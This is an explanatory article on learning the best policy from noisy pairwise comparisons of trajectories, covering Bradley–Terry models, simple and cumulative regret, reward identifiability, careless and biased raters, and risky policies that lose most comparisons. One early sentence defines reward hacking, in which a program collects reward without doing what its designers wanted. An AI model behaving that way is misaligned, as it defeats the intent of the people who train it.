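# Finding the best policy from noisy comparisons of trajectories

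## What must the learner find, and what is it told?

Preference-based reinforcement learning studies how a program can learn to act well from comparisons alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program receives a number (the reward) after each action and, over many attempts, shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. In preference-based learning, a rater, who may be a person or another model, looks at two attempts and says which is better. The program has to work out a good way of behaving from many such answers, some of which will be wrong. Theoretical papers often call this problem reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although outside theory that name usually means a particular method for training chatbots.

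Learning from comparisons is appealing because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which one. A rough substitute can lead to reward hacking, in which the program collects the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano's team also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

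### The decision process

The standard model of the environment is an episodic Markov decision process. Each episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon, and then the environment resets. At each step the environment is in some state s, the learner picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. In the simplest version, called tabular, the number of states S and the number of actions A are both finite, so the learner can keep a table with an entry for every state-action pair. At the start, the learner knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards.

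A policy π specifies how to choose an action in each state. The choice can be random and can depend on the step of the episode. A trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …) is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. Each state-action pair has a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1. A trajectory's return, r(τ), is the sum of its rewards, so it lies between 0 and H. Because transitions are random, one policy can produce trajectories with different returns. The value of a policy, V(π), is its expected return. The best policy π* has the highest value, V*.

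For a language model in conversation, the state is everything said so far, an action is the next reply, and a trajectory is the whole conversation. With this case in mind, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* for judging whole trajectories, because a user's satisfaction often emerges only after several exchanges.

### One bit per pair

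An ordinary reinforcement learner would see r(s, a) at every step. Here the learner never sees it. In the set-up of Agnihotri and colleagues it has K rounds, and each goes like this:

1. From everything seen so far, the learner chooses two policies, π and π′.
2. It runs each for one episode and gets two trajectories, τ and τ′.
3. The rater compares them and returns one bit: 1 for τ, 0 for τ′ (the coding varies between papers).

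After the last round the learner outputs a single policy π̂, and only that policy counts.

The learner sees every state and action in both trajectories but not the rewards, so it can learn the transitions as an ordinary reinforcement learner does. It can request comparisons only between trajectories it has actually run, so it must reach a rarely visited state before it can get feedback on it. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) make this restriction an explicit rule in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, because people may struggle to judge artificial inputs such as random pixels.

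The bit is noisy. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers τ to τ′) = σ(r(τ) − r(τ′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A link function turns a difference in return into a probability, and in this model it is the logistic function σ. Equal returns give 1/2. A larger difference makes the answer more certain, but the effect soon levels off. A difference of 5 already gives 0.993, so the answers barely distinguish 5 from 10. This flatness weakens theoretical guarantees through a constant κ, which is one over the smallest slope of the link function on the range of possible differences. Christiano and colleagues liken the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Their fitted version added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people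 make mistakes even when the comparison is obvious.

A small example shows how much less information a comparison gives than a reward. Each episode has H = 2 steps, and at each step the learner goes left (L) for a reward of 0 or right (R) for a reward of 1. Both first moves lead to the same second state. Of the four trajectories, LL returns 0, LR and RL return 1, and RR returns 2. A learner that sees noiseless rewards needs two episodes. It runs LL and records 0 and 0, then runs RR and records 1 and 1. It has now tried both actions at both steps, so it knows that RR is best.

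A learner that sees comparisons can pair the four trajectories in six ways.

| Pair | Difference in return | Chance that the rater picks the first |
|---|---|---|
| RR against LL | 2 | σ(2) ≈ 0.88 |
| RR against RL or LR; RL or LR against LL | 1 | σ(1) ≈ 0.73 |
| RL against LR | 0 | σ(0) = 0.50 |

Suppose the learner compares RR with LL and the rater picks RR. A rater of this kind picks LL 12% of the time, so one answer is weak evidence. The answer also doesn't show which move made the difference, since RR would tend to win even if only one of the two right moves earned anything. To find that out, the learner has to compare RR with RL and with LR, and in those comparisons the rater gives the correct answer only 73% of the time. Asking five times and taking the majority raises this to about 88%, provided the answers are independent, and it takes eleven to pass 95%. RL and LR are equally good,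 so the rater chooses between them at random, but the learner needs a great many answers to distinguish this from a slight preference. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) describes the lost information as both magnitude and timing, since a single bit replaces the size of the rewards and their allocation to steps.

### What counts as success

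Exact best-policy identification requires the learner to find π* itself, which is often too strict a goal. When two policies have nearly equal value, telling them apart takes an enormous amount of data and gains almost nothing. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, add that the exact goal becomes infeasible as some state becomes harder and harder to reach, since a policy that is optimal everywhere must also act correctly there.

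Most work therefore sets an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, and requires

P(V(π̂) ≥ V* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the output policy must come within 0.1 of the best expected return in at least 95% of runs of the whole learning process. This is an (ε, δ)-PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct"; Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, trace its use in reinforcement learning to a 1994 paper by Fiechter. The shortfall itself has a name, simple regret:

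simple regret = V* − V(π̂).

Tirinzoni et al. fix ε and δ and let the learner decide when to stop, while Agnihotri et al. fix the number of rounds and aim to minimize simple regret.

Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall of everything the learner did along the way. Each round runs two policies, πₖ and π′ₖ, and the definition that Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, use charges for the average of the two:

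R(K) = Σₖ [V* − (V(πₖ) + V(π′ₖ))/2], summed over the rounds k = 1, …, K.

In the two-step example, a round that compares RR with LL has regret (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The only round with zero regret compares RR with RR, and the learner gets no information from it because the rater is choosing between identical trajectories. A learner that observes noisy rewards, by contrast, gets another measurement of the best policy each time it runs it. With comparisons, a learner that keeps its cumulative regret low increasingly compares trajectories of nearly equal value, which the rater has little basis for choosing between.

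### From cumulative regret to a good policy

A learner with low cumulative regret can still output a good policy. It keeps all 2K policies it has run and outputs their mixture, which draws one of them at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The expected return of the mixture is the average over the 2K policies, so its simple regret is exactly R(K)/K. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) states the corresponding identity for bandits, which are problems with a single decision and a numerical reward. If R(K) is at most C√K for some constant C, the simple regret is at most C/√K, so it is at most ε once K reaches C²/ε². Each round takes two episodes, which gives the usual figure of about 1/ε² episodes, and halving the error takes four times as many.

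Regret that grows faster than √K can also be converted into a number of episodes. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general rule that regret of f·K^(1−α) translates into (f/ε)^(1/α) episodes. Pavlovic and colleagues prove a regret bound for environments in which rewards and transitions are smooth functions of state and action, with an exponent that depends on how smooth they are. When their smoothness parameter equals the number of dimensions, the bound grows like K^(5/6), so α = 1/6 and the conversion gives about 1/ε⁶ episodes. At ε = 0.1 that is a million episodes, compared with a hundred for √K regret, ignoring constants and logarithms. As the functions become smoother, α approaches 1/2 and the number of episodes approaches the 1/ε² that √K regret gives.

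A mixture of thousands of policies is awkward to hand over. The learner could instead draw one policy from it and keep that, but then the guarantee holds only on average over the draw. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that turning this into a guarantee with probability 1 − δ using Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity can far exceed its mean, raises the requirement from C²/ε² to C²/(ε²δ²). At δ = 0.05 the extra factor is 400, compared with only about log(1/δ), or 3, for the mixture. Tirinzoni and colleagues point to a refinement that reduces the factor for a single policy to log²(1/δ), about 9. Apart from the dependence on δ, the conversion loses nothing in the worst case. For ordinary tabular reinforcement learning it gives on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, and no method can guarantee a better rate across all environments.

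It does need a regret bound that the learner can compute in advance, because otherwise the learner cannot know when to stop. Tirinzoni's group constructs an environment with many optimal actions where this matters. A learner there soon behaves almost perfectly, but no method can certify its chosen policy as good at the required confidence until much later.

### Practice that nobody grades

The two goals also conflict in a way that the worst case does not show. Bubeck and colleagues give two examples. In a clinical trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are patients and every wrong treatment does harm, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company testing cream formulas cares about the product it finally sells, and testing a poor formula does it no more harm than testing a good one.

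In bandits, the smaller the cumulative regret a learner guarantees, the larger its simple regret must provably be. The best achievable cumulative regret grows like the logarithm of the number of trials, and a learner that attains it has simple regret that shrinks no faster than some power of that number, whereas trying all options equally often makes simple regret shrink exponentially. This result concerns long runs, but in short and moderate ones, learners built for low cumulative regret sometimes had lower simple regret as well.

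In sequential problems the conflict is more concrete, because what a learner can find out depends on which states it visits. Wagenmaker and colleagues describe a start state with two actions. The better one usually leads to a state X, but with a small probability p it leads to a state Y. The worse one always leads to Y. A learner that minimizes cumulative regret keeps choosing the better action, so it reaches Y in only a fraction p of its episodes. If the two actions available in Y differ in value by Δ, it needs about 1/(pΔ²) episodes to tell them apart. A learner judged only on its output policy can take the worse action every time and needs about 1/Δ² episodes. With p = 0.01 that is about a hundredth as many, although it takes the worse action in all of them. The advantage depends on the accuracy demanded. A wrong choice in Y lowers the value of the output policy by only pΔ, so if ε is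 larger than that, neither learner needs to explore Y.

These results assume numerical rewards, but the second argument depends on which states the learner visits, so it also applies to comparisons. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives both versions of an algorithm that learns from comparisons. In each round, the algorithm draws a random reward function, computes a near-optimal policy for it, and has the rater compare one trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. For low cumulative regret, the draws centre on the current estimate of the reward, so the policies improve as the estimate does. For pure exploration, the draws centre on zero, and the learner runs policies suited to reward functions in the directions where it is still unsure. Those policies may be bad in every round, because the learner uses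 its estimate of the reward only to choose the final output.

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that simple regret is the natural measure for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, because evaluation there tends to focus on the finished system. This is convincing when the practice conversations are with paid raters. A system that learns from live users is closer to the clinical trial, because its mistakes during learning affect the people it is meant to help.

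### Episodes and answers

Counting rounds combines two measures, sample complexity and query complexity. Sample complexity is the number of episodes or steps the learner needs for a given accuracy and confidence, and query complexity is the number of comparisons it needs. In the basic protocol their ratio is fixed, since K rounds take K comparisons, 2K episodes and 2KH steps. But a learner need not consult the rater after every pair. It can run thousands of episodes to learn how the environment works and submit only a few pairs for comparison. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, count steps and comparisons separately because comparisons come from human workers and often cost more than exploration.

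In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per answer. With 700 answers, the program nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. For Atari games, the team collected 5,500 answers, which took roughly five hours of work, and the results were more mixed. Raters saw less than 1% of what the program did. Having people rate every step would have been impractical, since such programs can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

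Comparisons can be scarce without being expensive. Once the team had reduced the number of comparisons this far, it estimated that an Atari run needed about $25 of computing and $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage, and concluded that further savings on comparisons would bring diminishing returns. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares language models post-trained on human and on machine-generated preference data under equal dollar budgets. The synthetic data achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. On helpfulness, human data caught up only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and on summarization it did not catch up at any budget tested. Query complexity is the tighter constraint when people make the comparisons. When a cheap model makes them, query complexity may matter no more than the cost of generating the trajectories, and the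 concern becomes whether the model's preferences are the ones the designers want.

### Origins

The problem grew out of dueling bandits, its one-decision version (H = 1), in which the learner picks two options and sees which wins. Yue and Joachims published an early treatment in 2009. Akrour and colleagues extended the idea to preferences over longer behaviour from 2011, as did Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli in 2012, and Fürnkranz and colleagues gave a formal framework the same year. These systems were small. Akrour's handled a few discrete states or four degrees of freedom, with hand-made features, and Wilson's learned from simulated raters. Researchers also tried asking for preferences between single actions or single states. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reports that trajectories became the most common choice because experts can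 judge them by their results, whereas judging an action's long-term merit requires knowing what will follow. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks. By replacing whole trajectories with short clips, they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments with less than ten times the human time. The first regret analysis, by Novoseller and colleagues, did not come until 2019 and held only in the limit of unlimited data. Xu and colleagues gave the first guarantee for a finite number of steps and comparisons in 2020, and Agnihotri and colleagues gave the first Bayesian bounds on simple regret in 2026.

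## What can noisy comparisons reveal about the reward?

If the learner could query every pair of trajectories without limit, it would learn exactly how often each trajectory beats every other. It still could not determine the full reward function, but much of the missing information does not affect the choice of policy.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

In the Bradley–Terry model, the rater's answer depends only on the difference between two returns. Adding 5 to every return leaves these differences unchanged, so no comparison can detect it. It also raises the value of every policy by 5, so the best policy stays the best. Adding a positive constant to the reward of each step, however, would favour longer episodes wherever lengths vary, and comparisons between long and short trajectories would reveal the change.

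Comparisons of whole trajectories also cannot determine how a return is divided among the steps. In the two-step example, L earns 0 and R earns 1 at both steps. Suppose instead that L earns 0.5 and R earns 1.5 at the first step, while L earns −0.5 and R earns 0.5 at the second. All four trajectories keep their returns, so the rater's answers would be the same. A learner that knew all rewards lie between 0 and 1 could rule out this alternative, but only because the true rewards include both 0 and 1.

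Potential shaping generalizes this change. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, these additions sum to Φ at the last state minus Φ at the first. If Φ is zero at the end of every episode and equal across all start states, every return shifts by the same constant. In the example, Φ is 0.5 at the second state and zero elsewhere.

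With logistic noise of known strength and unlimited data, comparisons of full trajectories determine the per-step reward up to this kind of shaping and arbitrary changes on transitions that the learner can never reach, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Neither the shaping nor the changes on unreachable transitions affect which policy is best in the environment where the comparisons took place. Their version discounts later rewards and applies the same discount to the shaping term.

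The unreachable transitions matter if someone reuses the learned reward in another environment. If a robot learns in a building without stairs, its reward values on stairs are arbitrary, and no comparison from that building could have corrected them. Potential shaping is harmless even in the new environment, because it preserves the best policies in every environment. Skalse and colleagues show that comparing fragments of trajectories would also remove the shaping ambiguity, provided the rater can compare fragments as short as a single step with an empty one. A learner that only has to output a good policy for one environment does not need fragment comparisons.

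Raters of language models usually compare two replies to the same prompt, so the hidden constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This is harmless too, because the model does not affect which prompts it gets.

### Why a perfect rater would reveal less

A learner might also fail to find out how large the gaps between returns are, and noise helps with this. In the two-step example, RR beats LL 88% of the time and RL 73% of the time. Inverting the logistic function, Δ = log(p/(1 − p)), turns these frequencies into gaps of 2 and 1. A rater who never made a mistake would pick RR every time in both comparisons, so the learner would find out that RR is better than LL and RL, but not by how much.

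This can leave the best policy undetermined, as Wang and colleagues show with a small example. The learner makes one choice and ends in state s₁, s₂ or s₃. Action a leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability, and action b always leads to s₂. A perfect rater ranks s₁ above s₂ and s₂ above s₃. Two sets of returns for these states fit this ranking equally well. If the returns are 0.5, 0 and −1, a is worth −0.25 on average and b is worth 0, so b is better. If they are 1, 0 and −0.5, a is worth 0.25 on average, so a is better. Further comparisons of these outcomes by the perfect rater can't show which action is better. With a Bradley–Terry rater, a few hundred answers would be enough, because s₁ would beat s₂ 62% of the time with the first set of returns and 73% with the second.

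Wang and colleagues state the result as a condition on the link function. If the function's slope has no positive lower bound, the best policy can be indeterminate. The perfect rater is the extreme case, because its link function jumps from 0 to 1 at a gap of zero and is flat everywhere else.

A perfect rater could still settle the choice by comparing gambles, for instance s₂ for certain against an even chance of s₁ or s₃. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived numerical utilities from such choices in the 1940s. Skalse and colleagues prove that a full set of these preferences would determine the reward up to a positive scale factor and the harmless changes above. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that rescaling and shifting the returns corresponds exactly to rescaling and shaping the per-step rewards. But a rater who watches two trajectories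 sees only two outcomes, not the odds that produced them.

The sizes of reward gaps matter because a policy has to weigh outcomes by their probability. If the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state, the best policy produces the best trajectory, so the ranking is enough. The ranking is also enough for picking one reply from a set of candidates. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model post-training in this way, with candidate replies whose true rewards follow a normal distribution. The achievable gain in reward grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, until a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point becomes the main constraint. This holds for both perfect and Bradley–Terry labels, and noise affects only the constants. In their experiments with a large reward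 model as the rater, the same kind of curve fitted the results even when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. Noise is therefore mostly a nuisance for one-step choices, but it becomes useful when actions have uncertain consequences.

### When the link function is unknown

Turning a frequency into a gap requires the link function, and nobody knows the true one for human raters. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be indeterminate even if the learner has narrowed the link down to two candidates. Their candidates are the logistic function and a bent line, which rises from 1/2 with slope 1 up to a gap of 0.3 and with slope 0.516 after that. Both can produce the same three frequencies:

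| Pair | Share won by the first | Gap if the link is logistic | Gap if it is the bent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ against s₂ | 0.70 | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| s₂ against s₃ | 0.80 | 1.386 | 0.3 |
| s₁ against s₃ | 0.903 | 2.233 | 0.5 |

Action b again leads to s₂, whose return we can set to zero. Action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ with probability 0.39 (the paper swaps these two probabilities). Under the logistic link, the expected return of a is 0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386 = −0.024, so b is better. Under the bent line, it is 0.61 × 0.2 − 0.39 × 0.3 = 0.005, so a is better. The learner can therefore know the transitions and all three frequencies exactly and still be unable to tell which action is better.

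A wrong choice here loses only about 1% of the range of returns, and the link function changes which action is better only if a's chance of reaching s₁ is between 0.60 and 0.62. The effect is small because the two link functions have such similar shapes. If the learner knows only that the link is increasing, it can infer from the three frequencies only that the gap between s₂ and s₃ is larger than the gap between s₁ and s₂. It then can't tell which action is best if a's chance of reaching s₁ is anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

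More outcomes would narrow down the possible rewards. Two pairs of trajectories with the same win frequency have the same reward gap, whatever the link function. A learner with many finely spaced trajectories could therefore look for one whose reward is halfway between those of two others, and build a scale by repeated halving.

Another approach is to change what the rater compares. In *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025), the rater compares two batches of D trajectories, one from each policy, by their average return. The average return of a large batch is close to the policy's value, so the better policy wins more than half of the comparisons under any increasing link that is symmetric around zero. The algorithm uses only the sign of the difference between the two policies' values. It nudges the policy's parameters in a random direction, takes a majority vote over many pairs of batches, and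 moves the parameters in that direction if the nudged policy wins or in the opposite direction if it loses.

In the three-state example, batches of two are enough for the majority to favour the right action under either link. A batch from a beats a batch from b 49.7% of the time if the link is logistic and 50.5% of the time if it is the bent line. Detecting such small margins would take tens of thousands of answers, though. Zhang and Ying's general analysis has a similar limit. The vote may fail to separate policies whose values differ by less than about H/√D, which is 1 for H = 10 and batches of D = 100. They also need the link to have a positive slope at zero, and they prove convergence only to a policy that small changes cannot noticeably improve, which may not be the best one. They acknowledge that people may be poor at averaging over large batches.

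### How much one answer contributes

Even with the right link function, some answers are worth far more than others. Let Δ be the gap between two returns, p = σ(Δ) the chance that the better trajectory wins, and y the answer, 1 or 0. The log-likelihood of Δ after one answer is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

For the logistic link, the derivative of this with respect to Δ is just y − p. The variance of that derivative is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how much one observation narrows down an unknown number. Since y is 1 with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is also the slope of the logistic function:

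I(Δ) = σ′(Δ) = p(1 − p).

After n independent comparisons, the estimate of Δ has a standard error of about 1/√(n·I(Δ)), so reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100/I(Δ) comparisons.

| Gap Δ | Share won by the better trajectory | Information per answer | Comparisons to estimate Δ within 0.1 (one standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | about 510 |
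| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | about 950 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | about 5,700 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | about 40,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 2.2 million |

Large gaps take many comparisons to measure because the estimate depends on counting upsets, the rare comparisons that the worse trajectory wins. At a gap of 6, upsets occur about once in 400 comparisons, and only their frequency distinguishes a gap of 6 from a gap of 7. In 40,000 comparisons there are about 100 upsets, give or take 10. This 10% uncertainty in the count produces an uncertainty of 0.1 in the estimated gap.

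This precision is often unnecessary, because the learner only has to know that a trajectory is terrible to discard it. The exception is again when outcomes depend on chance. If an action ends in disaster one time in ten, its expected value differs by 0.4 depending on whether the disaster lowers the reward by 6 or by 10. That difference may well decide whether the action is worth the risk, yet the rater's answers are nearly the same in both cases.

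A learner with intermediate trajectories can use fewer comparisons by splitting a gap of 6 into three gaps of 2, estimating each one separately and adding the estimates. To keep the total standard error at 0.1, each smaller gap needs about 2,900 comparisons. The total is about 8,600, roughly a fifth of what the direct comparison takes. Splitting further does not help, because the errors of the pieces add up. The best way to measure a large gap is therefore to compare trajectories that are clearly but not overwhelmingly different.

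### The constant κ

Theoretical guarantees usually have to hold whatever pairs the learner ends up comparing, so they depend on the smallest slope that could occur, through the constant κ:

κ = 1 / min σ′(x), with the minimum over all possible return differences x.

Return differences range from −H to H, and for the logistic link κ = e^H + 2 + e^(−H). κ is about 9.5 for H = 2, 405 for H = 6, 22,000 for H = 10 and nearly 500 million for H = 20.

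How badly this affects a guarantee depends on the analysis. The regret bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues has a factor of √κ, whereas the earlier bound of Pacchiano and colleagues has a factor of κ. When the bounds are converted to a number of rounds, these factors become κ and κ², which are about 405 and 164,000 at H = 6. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that expressing the uncertainty about the reward differently removes κ at that stage of the proof, but κ then reappears in the regret. Wang and colleagues' method converts comparisons into approximate rewards for an ordinary learner, and κ² multiplies the number of comparisons but not the number of episodes.

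These are upper bounds, so a learner may do much better than they guarantee. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of slope could replace the global minimum and weaken the exponential dependence on H. The calculation with three gaps of 2 suggests why this is plausible, since a learner that can choose its comparisons need not rely on the flattest part of the curve.

The exponential growth also depends on how the rater's noise changes as episodes get longer. The formula assumes that the noise stays the same while the possible difference in returns grows, so a rater judging very long trajectories becomes almost infallible on the most unequal pairs. If the noise grows with the trajectories, the rater instead follows σ(Δ/β) for some scale β above 1. With β = 10, estimating a gap of 10 to within 0.1 takes about 51,000 comparisons instead of 2.2 million, but estimating a gap near zero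 to the same precision takes 40,000 instead of 400. Some analyses assume a linear link, which has the same slope everywhere. To keep probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole range, that slope can be at most 1/(2H), so its inverse grows only in proportion to the horizon. Which assumption best fits real raters is an empirical question. The answer matters for the theory of language-model post-training, where an exponential dependence on the range of rewards also appears.

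### Careless raters

So far the rater's noise has matched the learner's model. The simplest departure is a rater who sometimes gives the wrong answer by accident, whatever the trajectories are. Suppose one answer in ten is reversed this way. A gap of 6 then gives a win rate of 89.8%, which a learner unaware of the errors interprets as a gap of 2.2. A gap of 1 shrinks much less, to 0.78. The ranking stays the same, but because the largest gaps shrink the most, the learner will underestimate how bad disasters are. In effect, it is using the wrong link function. If the error rate is known, the learner can include it in the model, as Christiano's team did by allowing for random answers.

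When the error rate is unknown, a learner can try to spot the wrong answers. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so an answer that strongly contradicts the current reward model is probably a mistake. RIME trains on answers that are plausible under the model and sets aside those whose disagreement with it exceeds a moving threshold. It reverses an answer if the model gave it a probability below one in a thousand.

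On six simulated robot tasks with up to 30% of the answers reversed, RIME mostly did much better than methods without such a filter. On one walking task with 30% errors, it scored 741, against 431 for the method it was built on. But its performance fell steeply as errors became more common. With 10,000 comparisons on a button-pressing task, its success rate was 99.9% at 10% errors, 92% at 20% and 39% at 30%. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the success rate at 30% errors to 80%.

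Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no background in robotics judge attempts at a backflip. The students' answers disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward nearly 40% of the time, but RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of these answers. This is encouraging, but it is only one task, and some of the disagreement may reflect a different idea of a good backflip.

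Random reversals are usually the easiest errors to filter, because they follow no pattern. But people often make mistakes that do follow one, such as confusing trajectories that look alike or overlooking small but important details. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME on errors of this sort, at rates from 10% to 40%. The errors fell on similar-looking trajectories in one condition, depended on how much force the robot used in another, and fell on the pairs that the reward model rated closest in a third. RIME's performance dropped substantially in some of these settings, and in most of them methods with no filter did better. On the walking task, however, errors linked to force were easier to handle than random ones.

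RIME looks for surprising answers, so it misses reversed answers on pairs that the model scores as nearly equal, where no answer is surprising. A learner depends on these close comparisons late in training, when it is choosing between policies that are all fairly good. Li and colleagues found that language models acting as raters made errors with similar patterns, so replacing people with models does not remove the problem.

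### Persistent bias

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much damage such errors can do if the learner handles them as well as possible, without assuming that the errors follow any particular pattern. In each of K episodes, M raters compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal rater would prefer the learner's trajectory with some probability, and each actual rater may deviate from that probability. The only restriction is that each rater's deviations add up to at most ω over all K episodes.

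This budget covers many kinds of failure. Suppose a rater judges 9,000 comparisons well, then tires and guesses on the last 1,000. If the ideal rater would have picked the better trajectory 88% of the time, each guess deviates by 0.38, for a total of 380. A rater with a constant bias of five percentage points uses 500 over the same 10,000 comparisons.

Leaving out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the reward function, Shi and colleagues prove that their algorithm has regret of at most

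√(K/M) + ω,

and that no algorithm can guarantee less than the larger of √(K/M) and ω. Regret here is the shortfall in the probability of beating the reference policy, so it cannot exceed 1 per episode. The upper bound in this form assumes known transitions. If the learner has to discover them, a further term proportional to √K appears, and extra raters do not reduce it, because they all judge the same two trajectories.

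An example with two actions proves that ω is unavoidable. One action beats the reference policy more than half the time, by a margin of ω/K, and the other beats it exactly half the time. All the raters answer by tossing a coin, which keeps them within their budget but gives the learner no information about which action is better. Over K episodes, the learner loses an amount proportional to ω.

The averaging argument from cumulative regret also applies here when a learner is judged on its final policy. The mixture of all the policies it ran falls short of the best policy by about 1/√(KM) + ω/K. With K = 10,000 episodes, the first term is 0.005 for M = 4 raters and 0.001 for M = 100. If the raters share a constant bias of five percentage points, the second term is 0.05 in both cases, and collecting more answers does not reduce it. Extra raters stop helping once ω exceeds about √(K/M), which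 for four raters is an average deviation of only half a percentage point. If ω grows in proportion to K, no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall goes to zero.

Ignoring the deviations can be far worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased has regret of order ω√K, up to the maximum of K. With ω = 500 and K = 10,000, the regret reaches this maximum. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons it is still very uncertain about, where a small bias can cause the largest errors. It needs an upper bound on ω in advance, and its guarantee can fail if the true ω is higher. This is awkward in practice because measuring ω would require access to the ideal rater.

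### Raters who want different things

The idea of an ideal rater also assumes that there is one correct reward, but raters may disagree. Suppose a third of them consider trajectory A better than B by 6, and the other two thirds consider B better by 1.5. On average A is better by 1. But the first group almost always picks A, the second picks B 82% of the time, and a rater drawn at random picks A only 45% of the time. A learner that fits a single Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers therefore ranks B above A. This can happen without an unusual number of mistakes, because the logistic curve flattens out and the minority's strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one would.

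One person can also have conflicting aims, for example when judging a car's driving on both speed and safety. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets the rater reply that two trajectories are incomparable and treats this reply as evidence of a conflict between objectives, whereas many practical systems discard such pairs.

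The extra answer makes the reward harder to recover. With a single objective, the comparisons determine the returns up to an added constant, and fitting the usual linear rewards is a convex problem, so a standard optimiser will not get stuck at a poor solution. With two or more objectives, the comparisons leave more undetermined. Drago and colleagues also prove that the fitting problem is not convex under any model that behaves sensibly at the extremes, for example by answering "incomparable" when each trajectory is far better than the other on some objective. There is generally no single best policy, only a set of policies that trade off the objectives differently. Someone must decide how much speed is worth how much safety before the learner can output one of them.

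## Does the best policy win most of its comparisons?

When outcomes depend on chance, the best policy can lose most of its comparisons, because the rater judges single outcomes, whereas a policy's value is an average over outcomes. A learner looking for the best policy can therefore choose the wrong one if it runs two policies many times, asks the rater each time which trajectory is better, and keeps the policy that wins more often.

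### A better action that usually loses

In an example adapted from Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, a policy makes a single choice between a risky action and a safe one. The risky action returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0.5 otherwise, so its expected return is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. The safe action always returns 1. The risky action is better by 0.45 on average, but a noiseless rater prefers it only when it returns 10, which happens in 10% of comparisons.

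With Bradley–Terry noise it does better and still loses:

0.1 × σ(9) + 0.9 × σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44.

The noise helps because the rater often gets the close comparison between 0.5 and 1 wrong. But the 10 counts for at most one win, and so would any larger reward. In general, a policy's win rate is the average of σ(r(τ) − r(τ′)) over its possible trajectories. Applying σ to the average difference instead would give σ(0.45) ≈ 0.61. With more answers, a learner that counts wins only becomes more confident in the wrong action.

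The same effect can favor a policy that occasionally does very badly. Suppose the safe action returns 100, and a gamble returns 101 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's average return is 9.1 lower, yet it wins 90% of comparisons with a noiseless rater and 66% with a Bradley–Terry rater.

### Scoring trajectories or comparing batches

A learner that knows the link function can infer the gaps between individual trajectories, as in the three-state examples above, instead of counting wins for policies. In the first example, the gaps to the safe action's reward of 1 are 9 and −0.5. Weighting them by how often each outcome occurs gives 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the correct difference in expected reward.

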